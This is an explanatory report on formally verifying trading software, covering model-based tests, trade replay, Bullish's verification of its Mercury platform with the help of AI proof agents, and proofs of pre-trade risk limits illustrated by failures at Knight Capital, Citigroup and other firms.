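Adding boundary tests doesn't help when the engine has a feature that the model lacks, such as Hide Not Slide. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a tool that generates sequences of steps from a model and replays them on the real software. The tool found incorrect branches and variable assignments, but the paper calls the method unsound because it can miss behaviour that exists only in the code.

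Testing on random inputs offers some protection. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access permissions, proved properties of a model in Lean, wrote the production version in Rust, and compared the two on random inputs. The proofs and the random tests both exposed bugs before release. If a tester at EDGX had generated random orders from the engine's message format instead of the rulebook, some would have been Hide Not Slide orders.

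A real venue has many regions. To check whether a simple exchange used clients' identities in setting prices, the tool had to examine more than 400,000 regions, according to Ignatovich and Passmore's white paper, which Aesthetic Integration (2015) attached to a letter to the SEC. An engine that handles millions of orders a day could run that many tests quickly. Putting the engine into the right starting state for each test may take longer, although Imandra can translate a counterexample into messages in FIX, a standard format for orders, which a tester can send straight to the engine.

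*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes a successful use of tests generated from a model at the database company MongoDB. One of the company's products merges changes that several users have made offline. MongoDB was rewriting its server side in a new language, and the old and new versions had to resolve every conflict in the same way. Engineers spent about 40 hours modelling the six most complicated operations, all of which change lists, and used the model to generate tests for every combination of these operations on short lists.

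The method suited this program because the same changes always give the same result. A matching engine should likewise give the same result for the same sequence of orders and prices. But the engineers wrote the model by copying the old code and adapting its syntax, so the tests mainly showed that the new program agreed with the old one. A venue that made its model this way would be testing its engine against a copy of the engine's own code, and the engine could pass while still departing from the published rules.

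### Replaying a day's trading

When the trading venue IEX applied to become an exchange, Aesthetic Integration proposed in its letter that IEX submit its design as an executable model, run the model on each day's trading data and report every deviation to the SEC. The company had modelled UBS's form in less than a week and expected an exchange such as IEX to need no more than a month. Imandra now sells a "System Auditor" for such checks.

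To replay a day, an auditor loads the model with the orders left over from the day before, feeds it every recorded instruction and price update in sequence, and compares the model's trades with the engine's. After the first difference, the two order books no longer match, and later differences may only result from the first. The auditor therefore has to copy the engine's book into the model before continuing.

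MongoDB's engineers tried a similar method on their main database and gave up after ten weeks. The database keeps copies of its data on several servers, and a 345-line model described how the servers learn which changes a majority of them has stored. The engineers made the database log its state changes during existing tests, then checked whether the model allowed each sequence. Of 423 handwritten tests, 120 failed once logging was on. The engineers checked only five handwritten tests and one randomised test before they stopped, and only one of the five passed.

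In the randomised test, the log broke the model's rules after four steps, which left 2,683 steps unchecked. The cause was a real bug that the engineers already knew about. The database's majority count included servers that were still copying the data and could still lose it.

Other differences came from simplifications in the model. It assumed, for instance, that the database never has two leading servers at once, although this can briefly happen. The engineers added or changed 252 lines to bring the model closer to the software. This raised the number of states to check from about 42,000 to 371,000 and the checking time from two seconds to 14 minutes. Logging was harder still, and it took about a month of work to record a consistent snapshot while many parts of the program were running.

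For each difference, Davis and colleagues could fix the software, avoid tests that triggered the difference, change the model, or alter the log to match the model. They worried that altering the log might hide a real bug. If a trading venue's model represents a rule filing, the venue cannot simply change the model to match the engine, because the difference may mean that it has been breaking its own rules. It then has to fix the engine or file a rule change, as Direct Edge's exchanges did in 2014.

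Replay is probably easier for a matching engine than for a database, because in the simplest design the engine handles one instruction at a time, and the venue already has to record orders and trades. Garg and Sarswat's checker needed only those records. If several servers must first agree on the sequence of orders, that part of the system would pose the same problems as MongoDB's.

Logs can also be incomplete. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) presents a method in which a model checker fills in missing information by searching for values that fit the model. (TLA+ is a language for specifying systems whose parts run at the same time.) This lets the system log less, but it weakens the check. If a log omitted arrival times, the checker could accept a trade that broke time priority, because some set of arrival times would make the trade comply.

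### Running the verified program itself

Coq can translate a verified function into an ordinary programming language. Natarajan and his co-authors suggest that an exchange could use their OCaml or Haskell program as its matching engine, as well as for checking. The exchange would then not have to rewrite the matching rules by hand, and it would need replay only to find faults elsewhere in the system.

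Speed is one obstacle. Garg and Sarswat's faster program processed an average of more than 90,000 orders a second. But the slowest response also matters to an exchange, and a single large order can take much longer than average because it may match thousands of small ones.

Garg and Sarswat's theorem also has conditions that other software must meet. Besides increasing time stamps, it requires every order to have its own identifier, except that a new order may reuse the identifier of a deletion just before it. If the program that numbers incoming orders gives two of them the same identifier, the theorem doesn't cover what the engine does next.

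Violated assumptions of this kind caused the 16 bugs that *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found in three verified systems. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. They were all in places the proofs didn't cover. Most were in short pieces of unverified code that connected the verified part to everything else, and two were in the specifications. Faria (2017) pointed out on a system safety mailing list that the researchers also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none.

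Such proofs have been expensive. Falda puts the main protocol of IronFleet, one of the three systems, at 3.7 person-years.

### Bullish's verification of Mercury

Falda's June 2026 paper on Bullish's Mercury platform describes a less laborious approach, which leaves the production code in Java and uses generated assertions to check it against the specification. The paper covers Mercury's consensus protocol, by which the servers agree on a sequence of entries, and the arithmetic in its matching engine, Themis.

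The consensus protocol is Raft, in which the servers elect a leader that sends new entries to the others. An entry is final once a majority of the servers has stored it. Raft has had a formal specification since 2014, but programs that implement it still contain bugs, as Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes. Bullish had its own specification and proofs in TLA+, but the proofs relied on the 26 unproved statements.

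On April 26, 2026, a coordinating AI agent divided these statements among twenty specialist agents, which worked in four waves. The coordinator chose a suitable proof tool for each statement, and a specialist tried to write the proof. If the specialist failed, it had to report the failure, and the coordinator could then try another tool. One statement took less than two hours to prove in Coq, compared with an estimated 8 to 15 hours for a direct proof in TLA+.

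No agent could declare a statement proved. That decision belonged to the proof checkers and to the build system, the software that reassembles and tests the platform after every change. The build system checks three things:

- The TLA+ file names a particular theorem in the other tool.
- The other tool's checker has accepted that theorem.
- The theorem depends on no unproved assumptions beyond a short approved list.

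If any check fails, the build fails. The third check matters because Coq and Lean let users leave a gap in a proof and carry on, so an unfinished proof can look complete. With these checks, a mistaken agent wastes time but cannot get a faulty proof accepted unless the checker has a bug.

All 26 statements were still unproved after nine hours of preparation. The agents then proved ten in the tenth hour, eleven in the eleventh, and the last five by the fourteenth. The team had estimated that the whole 17-hour job would take one specialist five to seven months. Writing a proof took about half an hour, and Coq typically checked it in 34 seconds. The team had estimated that its older method would take 30 to 40 hours per statement.

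The result of zero unproved assumptions needs careful interpretation, because for 18 central statements the TLA+ file contains no proof and instead refers to a theorem in another tool. A person judged each theorem to be equivalent to the TLA+ statement, and was wrong in one case.

The statement covered every pair of the logs in which servers store entries, whereas the Coq theorem covered only pairs that had developed from a common earlier log. Another tool, Apalache, which searches all short sequences of steps, found a six-step counterexample to the broader statement. In response, Falda added the missing condition to the TLA+ version. Any later proof that needs the original statement must therefore first show that the condition holds.

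Coq and Lean have each proved theorems for all 18 statements, and for 14 of them the build system requires both proofs to succeed. This protects against a bug in one checker, but not against a mistranslation that both versions share. Apalache found the mismatch because it worked from the TLA+ specification rather than the Coq theorem.

Disagreements between tools can also be false alarms. PRISM, a tool for systems with random timing, reported that five statements failed, but the cause was a mistake in the PRISM model.

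### Two bugs in the arithmetic

Five components of Themis handle powers of ten, contract values, a fixed-point number format, funding rates and scaled prices. All pricing, fee and funding calculations go through them. Falda reports that six tools have checked each component: Coq, Lean, Why3, Apalache, Z3 and CBMC. CBMC checked a reference version written in C.

Bullish connects its Java code to the specifications with a tool that runs whenever the code is compiled. A programmer labels a Java class with the name of a TLA+ file and the invariants the class should satisfy. The tool translates each invariant into a Java method that tests it on live values. It also stores a fingerprint of the TLA+ file and regenerates the methods whenever the file changes. Failures of these methods in unit tests, which run small parts of the program on prepared data, revealed two serious bugs.

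The larger one was the trillionfold overcharge for funding on perpetual futures. Financial software often stores fractions as whole numbers with an agreed scale. If it stores funding rates in trillionths, a rate of 0.01% becomes 100,000,000. For a $10,000 position, the program multiplies 10,000 by 100,000,000 and must then divide by a trillion to get the correct payment, $1. If it skips the division, it charges the holder $1 trillion.

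Themis lacked such a conversion between the component for funding rates and the code that charged each account, so in certain sequences of events it would have overcharged accounts. Falda traces this to code that computed its own conversion constant instead of using the shared one, after which the two values no longer matched. An assertion exposed the fault after programmers reorganised the code around the shared components.

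The other bug was in the automated market maker, a pool of assets that trades at prices set by a formula. Themis divides the pool's supply into buckets. When an order needed only part of a bucket, Themis moved the right quantity but used the cost of the whole bucket. For example, if a bucket held 100 units costing $5,000 and the order needed 30, Themis would move 30 units but use a cost of $5,000 instead of $1,500. Ordinary testing had not found the bug, but the assertion failed the first time the team ran it on realistic test data.

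Neither bug contradicts the proofs, because a component for funding rates can be correct in all six tools while another part of the program uses its output wrongly. An ordinary test finds an error only if somebody has written down the right answer for that case. An assertion applies the same general rule to every case the tests reach, so even an unproved invariant would have caught both bugs. A proof makes a failed assertion easier to interpret. Either the code or the property may be wrong, as with the fairness property that Imandra refuted for UBS, but the code is more likely to be wrong if the team has already proved the property for the design.

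The paper's count of four production bugs includes the funding error but apparently not the partial-fill error, which it reports separately. The other three were in libraries that Mercury uses for reading and editing data and for web requests:

- In a memory allocator, a number could grow past its maximum and wrap round to a small value.
- A web-request parser counted the bytes it had processed in a way that the C language leaves undefined.
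- Functions for editing data broke the rules for using a memory allocator.

CBMC found all three the first time the team ran it on these libraries, although memory-checking tools and random testing had missed them. CBMC analyses the C code directly, so nobody had to show that a separate model matched the code.

### Where the connection is still weak

The rules that translate TLA+ into Java are written by hand and have unit tests but no proof of correctness. Suppose an invariant requires both that no balance is negative and that all balances add up to the pool's total. If the translator dropped the second condition, the generated Java check would still pass when money disappeared. Falda proposes either proving the translator correct or generating the Java checks directly from Coq.

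The assertions also cover only part of the specification, as only seven of the 18 central statements about consensus have checks in the Java code. Falda nevertheless writes that "production-code behaviour must satisfy the proved invariants by construction", because the assertions run in every unit test. This claim is too strong because unit tests reach a limited number of states, and the assertions would not catch a fault in any other state before release.

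Protection is weaker still in production, where Bullish switches some checks off completely. Others only count violations or, by default, also log warnings at a limited rate. None of them is meant to stop a trade. If the funding error had reached production, the assertions might have recorded it but would not have prevented the charge. An exchange has reasons for this choice, since every check takes time and a faulty assertion could halt a healthy market. It could still let a few fast checks block very large errors, such as a funding payment bigger than the position itself.

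### When the data or settings are wrong

All four methods compare software with a specification, and they can report no errors when the software is right but its inputs are wrong. Generated tests supply their own data, so they don't use the live price feed. A replay uses the engine's records, including any prices that were already out of date. Extracted code will correctly match orders against a wrong NBBO, and an assertion will detect the error only if one of the properties it checks concerns the inputs.

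One remedy is to turn the assumptions of a proof into checks on the data. An auditor can scan a day's records for duplicate identifiers and decreasing time stamps before replaying them. Lin and colleagues' netting program, which accepted negative amounts, needed a similar check. The corrected version rejects bad inputs inside the calculation and uses exact decimal numbers. CodeLogician then proved that the balances always add to zero and that netting never increases exposure.

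Such checks cannot detect data that is plausible but false. A stale best bid of $20.00 looks like a current one. To detect a stale price, the auditor needs a record of prices from another source and has to allow for normal delays. For example, the auditor could flag a midpoint trade only if its price matched no midpoint in the previous few milliseconds. Shortening this window would catch more slow feeds but also produce more false alarms.

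Settings need different treatment because the venue chooses them. A modeller can try to prove a property for every value a setting might take. If the proof succeeds, no change to that setting can break the property. If it fails, the counterexample contains a dangerous value, and programmers can make the engine reject it. Replaying a server's own trades can reveal that it still runs an old version of the engine, which tests of the new version on other servers will not show.

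The auditor also has to decide where the model gets its settings. Direct Edge, for example, changed its default sliding process without filing the changes. A model that copied the default from the engine each morning would have changed too, and the replay would have shown no difference. A model with the default fixed to match the published rules could have revealed the change as soon as an order that gave no instruction traded at a different price.

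## Verifying pre-trade risk checks

An order must pass checks in a broker's software before it reaches an exchange's matching engine. This software can be much simpler than a matching engine. Often it just adds up a few numbers and compares the total with a limit, and the proof that this works is short. Yet large firms have sent billions of dollars' worth of unintended orders to exchanges while many of their checks were working as designed.

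### What the law requires

In the US, the duty to run these checks comes from Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It covers brokers who trade for customers, customers who send orders through a broker's connection, and firms that trade with their own money. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to prevent:

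- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold fixed in advance, counting all of that party's trading together
- orders outside set limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker also needs controls for other legal requirements, such as the rules on short selling. It has to describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive has to certify annually that they comply, but nobody has to prove this mathematically.

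The broker must keep control of these checks itself, because a customer in a hurry has an incentive to loosen them. Under a narrow exception, a broker may assign specific regulatory checks by contract to a client that is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. SEC staff explained this exception in guidance summarised in JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*.

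The EU's equivalent is a technical standard known as RTS 6, which supplements the MiFID II directive and applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept the text after leaving the EU. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range, and maximum values and volumes for orders. It also limits the number of messages a firm may send. Trading venues must run their own price collars and size limits under the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, so an order normally has to pass two sets of checks. (The FCA is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.)

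Software can check a maximum order size from the order alone. An aggregate threshold is harder to check because it depends on every order the firm has already sent and on what has happened to those orders since.

### A position limit and its proof

Suppose a firm may own at most 75 units of a stock and may be short (have sold units it doesn't own) by at most 75. Let *P* be the firm's current position, which is negative when it is short, and let *L* be the limit. Let *B* be the total size of its open buy orders, those that have neither traded nor been cancelled, and *S* the total size of its open sell orders. A check that compared only *P* with *L* would do little to enforce the limit, because it would ignore open orders. A firm with no position could send ten buy orders for 70 units each before any of them traded, and the check would approve them all.

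The check has to keep two statements true at all times:

*P* + *B* ≤ *L* and *P* − *S* ≥ −*L*.

*P* + *B* is the firm's position if every open buy order trades and no open sell order does, and *P* − *S* is its position if every open sell order trades and no open buy order does. *B* and *S* are never negative, so if both statements hold, *P* itself is between −*L* and *L*.

To prove that the two statements are an invariant, the modeller goes through everything that can happen to the three numbers.

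| Event | *P* + *B* | *P* − *S* |
|---|---|---|
| *q* units of an open buy trade (*P* rises by *q*, *B* falls by *q*) | Unchanged | Rises by *q* |
| *q* units of an open sell trade (*P* and *S* both fall by *q*) | Falls by *q* | Unchanged |
| The venue confirms that it has cancelled *q* units of a buy | Falls by *q* | Unchanged |
| The venue confirms that it has cancelled *q* units of a sell | Unchanged | Rises by *q* |
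| The firm sends a new buy for *n* units | Rises by *n* | Unchanged |
| The firm sends a new sell for *n* units | Unchanged | Falls by *n* |

*P* + *B* must never exceed *L*, and *P* − *S* must never fall below −*L*. Trades and confirmed cancellations never raise *P* + *B* or lower *P* − *S*. Only new orders do, so the software has to test only those. It approves a buy for *n* units if *P* + *B* + *n* ≤ *L* and a sell if *P* − *S* − *n* ≥ −*L*. A firm that starts with no position and no orders is within both limits, and by induction it always will be.

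Suppose *P* = 40, *B* = 30, *S* = 80 and *L* = 75. Then *P* + *B* is 70 and *P* − *S* is −40, so the firm is within its limits. A trader now wants to buy 10 more. The check must refuse the order, even though the firm would end with 40 + 30 + 10 − 80 = 0 if every order traded. The market could move so that all the buys trade before any of the sells, and the firm would then hold 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 units, which is over the limit of 75. The firm could safely buy up to 5 more, or sell up to 35 more.

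Unless orders are linked so that they trade only as a set, the check refuses an order only when some possible sequence of trades would take the firm past its limit.

In code, the test for buys takes a few lines:

```
approve_buy(n):
    if n <= 0: return false
    if P + B + n > L: return false
    B = B + n
    return true
```

The first line is easy to leave out. Without it, somebody could "buy" −50 units, which would reduce *B* by 50 and let the firm buy 50 more units than it should. An attempted proof would fail without this line, since the table assumes that *n* is positive.

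The proof also assumes that whole numbers can be any size, but a 32-bit integer, a common format in software, stops at 2,147,483,647, or about $21.5 million if the program counts money in cents. Adding 200 million to 2 billion in this format usually gives about minus 2.1 billion, which is below every limit, so the check would approve the order. Tools that analyse the production code directly can find this fault, which a proof about unbounded numbers would miss.

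The table also has to be complete. Real systems let traders amend orders, and an amendment that raises an open buy from 10 units to 50 has to pass the check as if it were a new order for 40. Risk managers can also change the limit. If they cut *L* from 75 to 60 while *P* + *B* is 70, the invariant fails immediately. Before lowering the limit, the software should cancel at least 10 units of open buys and wait for the venue to confirm the cancellation.

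Limits in money need more care because prices move. If a customer may spend at most $1 million on purchases, the check can reserve each order's limit price multiplied by its size, and no trade can cost more than that apart from fees. For a market order, the check has to assume a maximum price, perhaps from the price collar. If the limit is on the current value of a customer's holdings, a rise in the share price can take the customer past it without any order, so no check on orders can prevent this. A modeller could prove at most that the software approves no order that would increase the excess.

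### How a correct formula fails

Brokers often send orders through several gateway programs at once. Suppose a firm has used 85 of its limit of 100, and two gateways each receive an order for 10 at nearly the same moment.

| Step | Gateway A | Gateway B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 85 | | 85 |
| 2 | | Reads 85 | 85 |
| 3 | Finds that 95 is within the limit and approves | | 85 |
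| 4 | | Finds that 95 is within the limit and approves | 85 |
| 5 | Writes 95 and sends its order | | 95 |
| 6 | | Writes 95 and sends its order | 95 |

The firm has now committed 105. The recorded total is also wrong, so an order for another 5 would pass and take the firm to 110. Each gateway applied the formula correctly, but the proof treated reading, testing and updating the total as a single event. The software did these in three steps, and another gateway could act between them.

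Ordinary testing can easily miss this, since the two orders have to arrive within a tiny fraction of a second of each other. A model checker tries every way the gateways' steps can interleave. Two gateways with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and in 18 of them both gateways read the total before either has finished, so the firm breaks its limit.

The fix is to reserve capacity in one indivisible step. Processors have an instruction for this, which replaces a stored number only if it still has the value that the program read earlier. Gateway A changes 85 to 95. Gateway B then tries to do the same, but fails because the stored number is no longer 85. It reads the new value, 95, calculates that another 10 would make 105, and refuses the order. A gateway must reserve capacity before it sends an order. If it crashes between the two steps, the firm loses some capacity until somebody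 corrects the record, but stays within its limit.

On one computer, a reservation usually adds a delay of well under a microsecond. But if the gateways are in data centres 50 kilometres apart, a signal through optical fibre takes about half a millisecond to travel there and back, and a firm that competes on speed would lose many trades by waiting that long.

Such a firm can divide the limit instead, giving each gateway an allowance of 50 that it can use without communicating with the other. The total then cannot exceed 100, but a gateway may have to refuse an order that the firm's overall limit would allow. If gateway A has used all 50 and gateway B only 35, A must refuse an order for 10 although the firm has 15 left. The gateways can move unused allowance from B to A, provided that B lowers its allowance before A raises its own. If A raised its allowance first, the two allowances would briefly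 add up to more than 100.

Cancellations cause a similar problem. Suppose a firm has a position of 40, an open buy order for 30 and a limit of 75, and a trader asks the venue to cancel the order. If the software releases the 30 units as soon as it sends the request, it will approve a new buy order for 35. But the old order may trade before the request arrives, leaving the firm with 70 units and another 35 on order, which could take its position to 105. The software therefore has to keep the 30 units reserved until the venue confirms the cancellation. If the venue's reply gets lost, they stay reserved until somebody finds out what happened, which is inconvenient but keeps the firm within its limit.

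A check can also use the wrong units. If a risk manager sets a limit of 100,000, meaning dollars, but the software counts shares, an order for 5,000 shares at $40 passes although it is worth $200,000. The proof does not catch this error, because the algebra is the same for shares, dollars and cents. The scale error at Bullish was of this kind. Programmers can reduce the risk by giving each number a type, such as "dollars" or "shares", so that the program will not compile if it compares one with the other.

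Finally, an order may bypass the check. The invariant then fails even if the formula is correct, because a trade changes *P* although the software never added the order to *B*. Ruling this out requires showing that, across the whole system, every order reaching a venue has a reservation. The usual way is to put the check in the last program before the venue and let no other program connect to the venue. In many of the failures regulators have penalised, an order took another path or changed after the check.

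### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital turned 212 small orders from retail customers into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, and it lost more than $460 million closing those positions.

The fault was in SMARS, the program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to venues. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

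In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the flagged orders arrived on August 1, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping.

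Knight had several checks, and none of them stopped the orders.

| Check | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders in three systems ahead of SMARS | The parent orders were fine, and the fault came later |
| Cap on prices, 9.5% beyond the best bid or offer | It did not apply to these orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored open orders, and Knight had no automatic limit for the whole firm |
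| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades | Nothing blocked orders when the account exceeded it |
| PMON, a program that displayed positions | It worked only after trades, sent no alerts, did not show the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy |

Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit had blocked orders automatically, it would probably have stopped SMARS within a few seconds. Instead, senior staff watched the account grow but could not tell where the trades came from. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers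 began to run Power Peg too.

A formal proof that the checks ahead of SMARS worked as designed would have changed nothing, because they already did. When the Market Access Rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reached much the same result without a proof. It listed the existing controls, confirmed that they functioned as intended, and concluded that Knight complied, but it did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

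The property that mattered is very similar to the position limit. If a parent order is for *Q* shares, of which *F* have traded and *O* are in open child orders, then *F* + *O* ≤ *Q* must hold. An attempt to prove this for Power Peg would have failed after the 2005 change. But Knight no longer used Power Peg, and people seldom verify code they think is unused.

A separate check on the orders leaving SMARS would have been more useful. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a check would need to know only the size of each parent order and the trades and child orders so far, so it could be small enough to verify completely. No error in SMARS could then make it exceed what customers had asked for. The check would have to be a separate program, because the eighth server missed the July update and would also have missed any check included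 in it.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced that the case was the first under the Market Access Rule.

### Citigroup's basket

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader entered 58 million in the field for units of a share index instead of the one for dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

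The trader then looked at a field that should have shown the basket's value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the price feed behind the field was unavailable and the software used a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

The order-entry system had "hard" blocks, which traders could not override, and "soft" blocks, which they could.

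| Check | Level | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each order | $2 billion | Hard | With the next check, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Shares in each order | 200 million | Hard | See above |
| Value of each order | $50 million | Soft | Trader overrode the warnings |
| Size of each order relative to the stock's average daily volume | 30% | Soft | Trader overrode the warnings |
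| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Soft | Could not find the value; trader overrode the warning |
| Value of the whole basket | None in London; $4 billion in New York | Hard | Missing |
| Size of each order relative to average daily volume | 95% | Hard | Covered only orders that did not go through Citigroup's trading algorithms |

The software put 711 warnings in one box and displayed only the first 18. Sixty-five of the warnings came from hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of large British banks and trading firms. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down. Another box then displayed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

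The orders went to CitiSmart, the system that runs the firm's trading algorithms. It refused seven and began to sell the other 284 in small pieces over the day. As prices fell, automatic controls suspended 242 orders. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived, but it suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised the threshold for this control from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

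Monitoring by other staff didn't help much. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and its replacement failed to act on 284 alerts. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email about the incident 20 minutes after it ended. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelled the orders three minutes later, about a quarter of an hour after placing them. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by about 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million.

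Both hard blocks worked, so proving their logic correct would have changed nothing. A proof tool could have helped if somebody had used it to check, for example, whether a basket worth more than $4 billion could get past them. A basket of three $1.5 billion orders would have got past, and one of 349 orders of just under $2 billion each could have reached almost $700 billion. The soft blocks do not affect this result, because a model has to allow for a trader overriding them.

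A modeller could also have checked that an order would meet the same hard blocks on both routes to the market. The 95% volume limit would have produced a counterexample immediately, because it did not cover the algorithms. The FCA found that if it had, it would have cancelled every order in the basket.

It made the same finding about a hard limit on the basket's value. That is probably right, but it assumes that the software could have calculated the value. The soft limit could not do so that morning because market data was missing, and the trader was able to carry on. Without that data, a hard limit would have helped only if it refused every basket whose value it could not calculate. The rule that missing data blocks a trade is easy to state as a property, and a model that included the failure of the price feed would also have revealed the price of −1.

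Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard limit for baskets in London, cut the limit for single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and extended the 95% volume limit to orders for the algorithms. The new basket limit is almost 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. If another trader adds one zero by mistake and enters $580 million, the basket limit will not block the order, and the firm will depend on its other limits and on people reading warnings. A proof can establish that software enforces a limit, but people still have to set the limit at a sensible level.

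The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised the firm for testing one system at a time and never following an order through all of them. An earlier incident, in May 2018, shows why this matters. A client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that many shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was over its size limit. Staff noticed the rejected buy order, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares' worth in time for the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sell order until the auction was over. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

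The exchange's size check had worked correctly. In the proof of the position limit, refusing an order is always safe because it leaves *P*, *B* and *S* unchanged. In actual trading, refusing an order is unsafe if it was meant to offset another order that trades. To cover this case, a model would need another property, such as that the software sends both orders or neither, but even that could not guarantee that both trade.

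### Orders that avoided a working check

A more recent Nasdaq settlement shows that a single coding error can let orders bypass a check. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a firm that paused customers' orders if they exceeded 40% of a stock's average daily volume, but exempted orders that stayed inside the firm. The error labelled one of the firm's trading algorithms as internal, although it sent orders to public markets, so its orders skipped the check from September 2020.

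The first serious incident was on January 11, 2023, when a customer's order to sell 140,000 shares, 384% of the stock's average daily volume, went through. The price fell from $0.13 to $0.0002 in less than a minute, and Nasdaq cancelled 76 trades. The firm paid $70,000.

At $0.13 a share, the order was worth about $18,000, so few limits on an order's value would have stopped it. The volume check was the right check for this order, and a proof of its formula would have succeeded. As with Barclays's subscriber categories, a model that took the label "internal" as an input would have missed the fault. To find it, the modeller would have had to define an internal order by where it went and then prove that every other order passed the volume check.

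Pre-trade checks have also missed amended orders. In 2017 Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, received an order to buy 3,850 shares at up to $53.81, which passed its price check. Twenty minutes later the client replaced the order and typed $5,393.00 by mistake. The firm did not check replaced orders and sent this one to an exchange at almost a hundred times the market price, as FX News Group's *Citadel Securities gets a slap on the wrist for violating Nasdaq rules* reported. A modeller would find the same event, the replacement of an order, missing from the table for the position limit.

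The same gap still existed in 2026, when TD Securities (USA) settled with the exchange Nasdaq Texas over faults that had lasted from November 2021 to April 2026. Some of the faults were at Cowen, a broker that merged into TD Securities. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, Cowen had not applied its price check to orders that clients amended electronically. It had also set its volume check at 500% of average daily volume, which it later cut to 30%. Until July 2025, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, it had no system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. The exchange fined TD Securities $85,000 and noted that Cowen had told four regulators in 2023 that it had fixed some of these problems or was fixing them.

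A limit can be set so high that it hardly matters. In January 2025, the SEC brought a case against Liquidnet over its credit thresholds and faults in its disclosures. The SEC found that from about 2019 to 2023, the firm often gave customers a default threshold of $1 billion regardless of their finances, and that it lacked systems to stop customers from exceeding their thresholds. A verified check would have enforced the thresholds, but it would not have corrected those that were set too high.

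In Britain, the FCA also warned wholesale banks in November 2026 to strengthen their controls on algorithmic trading after failures left some with unintended positions, according to *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026).

### Few published models

Published formal models of pre-trade risk checks are very hard to find. Nearly all the academic work on verified trading is about matching. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) suggests that a framework for verifying matching could help with other financial algorithms, but it does not model a risk check. Cervesato and colleagues cite an FCA review of how firms comply with the rules on algorithmic trading, but model only how a venue matches orders. Garg and Sarswat recommend their verified programs for monitoring exchanges, which handle orders after a broker's checks have finished.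 Brokers and software companies may well have private models, but outsiders cannot examine them.

There is no good public evidence of how much verification would reduce losses from faulty checks. The position-limit proof is elementary, and programmers have long written systems in which bank balances and airline seats are reserved in a single indivisible step. A useful published model would have to include complications such as several gateways, late or lost messages, amended orders and missing prices, and cover every route to the market. It would also have to be compared with a real broker's records.

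Some firms use more complicated limits that would be harder to model. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading by AI agents, gives the example of a limit on value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk of $1 million at 99% confidence means the firm estimates a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million in a day. Adding a position can lower this risk if it offsets another one, so the worst case is no longer simply that all the buys trade or all the sells do. Open orders in 20 stocks could trade in more than a million combinations, even if each order trades completely or not at all. A proof would also cover only the calculation, and the estimate could still be wrong because it depends on assumptions about how prices move.

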